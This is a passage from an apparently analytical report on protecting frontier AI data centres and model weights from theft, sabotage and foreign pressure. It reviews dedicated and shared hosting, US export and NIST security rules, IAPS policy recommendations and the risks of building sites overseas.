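| Shared layers it removes | Other tenants, outside networks, outside control plane, unescorted technicians | Ordinary two-way networking, general-purpose cloud software, most on-site staff |
| What remains | Chip makers, other suppliers, carriers between sites | Chip makers, builders and other suppliers |
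| Main loss of flexibility | No public service; training across sites very difficult | Delays; fixed software; few suitable customers |
| Main uncertainty | Vetting, chips, long-distance links, screening of data | Whether a complete facility works as designed |

RAND says operators could build such a facility today with proven technology, whereas Thiergart and colleagues are waiting for better chips. Both views can be right, because a site with fixed software and almost no visitors needs less from its chips than a site where hundreds of researchers train new models. But combining proven parts doesn't guarantee a secure facility, and RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step.

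### One tenant or a large cloud

A developer could take the smaller step of renting a site with no other tenants. This removes the risk that another tenant exploits a shared processor, breaks out of a container or plants a device in the next rack. Attacks could still come through the provider's engineers, maintenance contractors, firmware suppliers and carriers.

A single site also concentrates what an attacker wants. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), this is one way frontier AI sites differ from the telecoms and data systems that spies have long targeted.

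Concentration has opposite effects on theft and destruction. A thief needs only one copy of the weights. If each of *n* sites has an independent chance *p* of a successful theft in a year, the chance of losing the model is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the chance of theft at each site, is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that the model is stolen from at least one site is 2% with one site and 64% with 50. Someone who wants to destroy the model has to reach every copy. If the chance of destruction at each site is also 2%, the chance of losing every copy falls from 2% with one site to 0.04% with two. A developer worried about both theft and destruction could keep a single backup at a second, equally well-protected site. The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same, but attackers would probably put more effort into a site that held the only copies.

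Large clouds have advantages over a small operator's dedicated site. They can afford custom hardware like Amazon's, and they can fix a flaw for every customer within days, while a smaller operator may go months without installing a published patch. They also employ security teams that few new data-centre companies could match.

A large provider's scale also lets one mistake expose many customers, as the flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID did, and the theft of Microsoft's signing key showed that a huge company can have poor security. Size is useful when it funds better engineering, and a developer can check for that by asking about custom hardware, repair times and staff access.

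A dedicated cluster from a large cloud provider is probably the best available compromise for most frontier work. The developer gets the help of the provider's engineers and doesn't share the cluster with other tenants, but it is still exposed to the provider's insiders, and the provider may be a competitor. A small operator with a dedicated building could pose less risk of its executives stealing a model, since the operator has less use for one, but it could be more vulnerable to a state that attacks its network.

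### American rules on hosting

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify who uses their servers to train AI, much as banks verify their customers. Providers would have known more about who shared their hardware, but the checks alone wouldn't have stopped a hostile customer from reaching a developer's weights.

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) introduced a rule controlling advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models, whose developers haven't published them (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). According to Shah and Feldman, the rule restricted where companies could store weights and required data centres to have certain safeguards, such as keeping weights on separate servers from other companies' data.

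Requiring separate servers would have blocked leaks between tenants on one processor, but not attacks using a forged administrator token or by a dishonest technician. Frontier models already fill whole servers, so most large copies of them would have met this requirement. The rule's broader safeguards for data centres could have mattered more.

Shah and Feldman describe both efforts as "effectively dead". The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), an analysis from the first days of the Trump administration, had predicted that the concerns behind the January rule would still motivate the new officials.

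That prediction proved partly right. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the new rules also restrict remote access to advanced chips and servers. The rules are meant to keep China from using American computing power, which is a different problem from keeping spies away from American weights. They might still help protect weights a little if data centres have to learn more about their customers to comply.

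The Commerce Department drafted a restriction on selling Chinese equipment for use in US data centres, but Shah and Feldman say the administration shelved the draft in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing after a dispute over rare earths. By August officials were drafting a ban on Chinese-made devices in data centres, according to *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) reports that industry officials were anxious about how much equipment the ban would cover. A narrow ban might miss the cables and cooling systems that IAPS worries about, while a broad one could delay construction.

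NIST's draft analysis of AI data centres, which Guo and Tomlinson published for comment in July 2026, is closer to a security standard. It deals with insiders and threats between tenants, and describes a "trust dilemma" in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and operators have to protect the data centre from both groups' code. But it covers only the computing environment. NIST has left buildings, power, cooling, supply chains and staff to a related project, although developers have the least control over these parts of a rented site.

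The draft is voluntary for private companies, but that could change in practice. The law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that earlier NIST publications, including the catalogue behind FedRAMP, became conditions of federal contracts. It also notes that the draft puts more of the burden on operators than on tenants or model owners. If the draft became mandatory, this would help developers, because their hosts would have to meet requirements that developers now have to negotiate for. According to Wiley Rein, members of Congress have also proposed restrictions and oversight.

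Data centres also lack a US designation as critical infrastructure. As a result, no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to them or leading the response to an attack, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). The US advocacy group ARI (2026) wants a designation for the whole AI sector, more information sharing and more security research.

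A designation would help most with sabotage. The American Security Project's main concern is "continuity of compute", or keeping data centres running, and the theft of a model does not stop a data centre from running. A programme that measured success by uptime would not measure protection against theft, which is also a weakness of the Uptime Institute's Tiers.

### Four recommendations

IAPS argues that companies will spend too little on security if left alone, because they don't bear the full cost of a theft. Suppose, for illustration, that a measure costs $300 million and reduces the chance of losing a model by 2 percentage points. If the theft would cost the company $10 billion, the expected saving is $200 million, so the company does better without the measure. If the theft would also cost everyone else $20 billion, the total expected saving is $600 million, twice what the measure costs.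 A well-run company might therefore be less secure than the public would want.

IAPS makes four recommendations to Western governments:

1. **Write a security standard for AI data centres.** It would begin with current best practice and later add enough protection to stop the most capable states. Governments could require it in their contracts and export licences, and companies could use it to show insurers and customers how secure they are.
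2. **Pay for neglected research.** The priorities are protecting chips against side channels, securing hardware supply chains and preventing the theft of weights. In the United States, IAPS suggests two new programme managers at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.
3. **Share reports of incidents and near misses.** OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. IAPS wants relevant data centres included in a planned federal reporting rule, or at least in a voluntary scheme.
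4. **Move supply chains out of China.** Governments would first identify which components come from there, then use trade rules and export licences to discourage companies from buying them.

The NIST draft is a start on the standard, and it comes from the two offices that IAPS wanted to lead the work. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also supported incident sharing, ranking it second in importance for AI security and sixth in cost-effectiveness. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance, which suggests that they don't expect more secure facilities to be enough.

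Reporting would probably be the quickest of the four to start. Standards take years to write and new supply chains take years to build, whereas a company can report an intrusion as soon as it finds one. But reports cover only detected intrusions, and a developer may never learn about a break-in at its host unless the reporting duty applies to hosts too.

Cost and delay are the main objections to stricter requirements. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. If $10 billion of chips lose their value evenly over five years, a late building that leaves them idle for six months costs $1 billion, which may be far more than the cost of the locks and shielding.

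Waiting also has a downside, because companies are now building the sites that will hold the next generations of models, and protection is harder to add later. A government could limit the disruption by applying the strictest requirements only to sites that hold the most capable models, and by publishing those requirements before construction starts.

Space is also scarce. Shah and Feldman write that vacancy rates are near zero for the third year in a row, so tenants accept whatever space is available. An AI developer can hardly insist on shielded rooms or on choosing its neighbours. Strict rules in one country could also push construction to places with weaker ones.

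### Building overseas

The Brookings paper, which begins a nine-month research project, sets out four kinds of risk for frontier sites outside the United States. Google's philanthropic arm helps fund the project, and Google has an interest in the findings because it is a large cloud provider.

Theft and sabotage are among the risks. Shah and Feldman think tampering is much easier abroad, away from American oversight. IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centres outside the West and considers those sites especially vulnerable.

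Local law is another risk. A host government may have legal powers to make a company hand over data or change how it operates, and even close allies' laws may conflict with American interests. Unlike a dishonest technician, the people demanding access would be acting lawfully. Keeping decryption keys in another country would give a developer some protection, but the host country could still reach the weights in a running server.

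Dependence on a host country could build up slowly. A large data centre is expensive to replace, so a government that hosted enough of them could use them as leverage in a dispute. Brookings compares this dependence with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but thinks AI data centres are unlikely to become that concentrated.

Physical attack is the most immediate danger. The Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 damaged three of Amazon's sites, cut their power and set off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming and air defences as possible protection, but doubts that these would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones. None of these measures would protect the power lines outside the facility.

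The United States may still need some foreign capacity, because connecting new domestic sites to the grid can take years and some counties have stopped approving data centres. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia offer cheap energy, permissive planning rules and investment, and in May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in both countries.

Brookings therefore asks which work belongs in which country, and under what conditions. Public inference services work better when they run near their users, so developers have a practical reason to put some of that work abroad. Training depends much less on location, which weakens the technical case for doing it in a riskier country, though cheap power and available sites may still favour one.

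This division would keep checkpoints and unreleased models out of the most exposed facilities. It wouldn't protect a released model, because each foreign inference site would still hold complete copies of the weights. Shah and Feldman propose that the United States support secure data-centre hubs abroad, which would give American companies and their allies an alternative to sharing a building with Chinese tenants. Someone would still have to define "secure" for these hubs, and American regulators have little authority to inspect a building in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur unless the host government or the landlord agrees.
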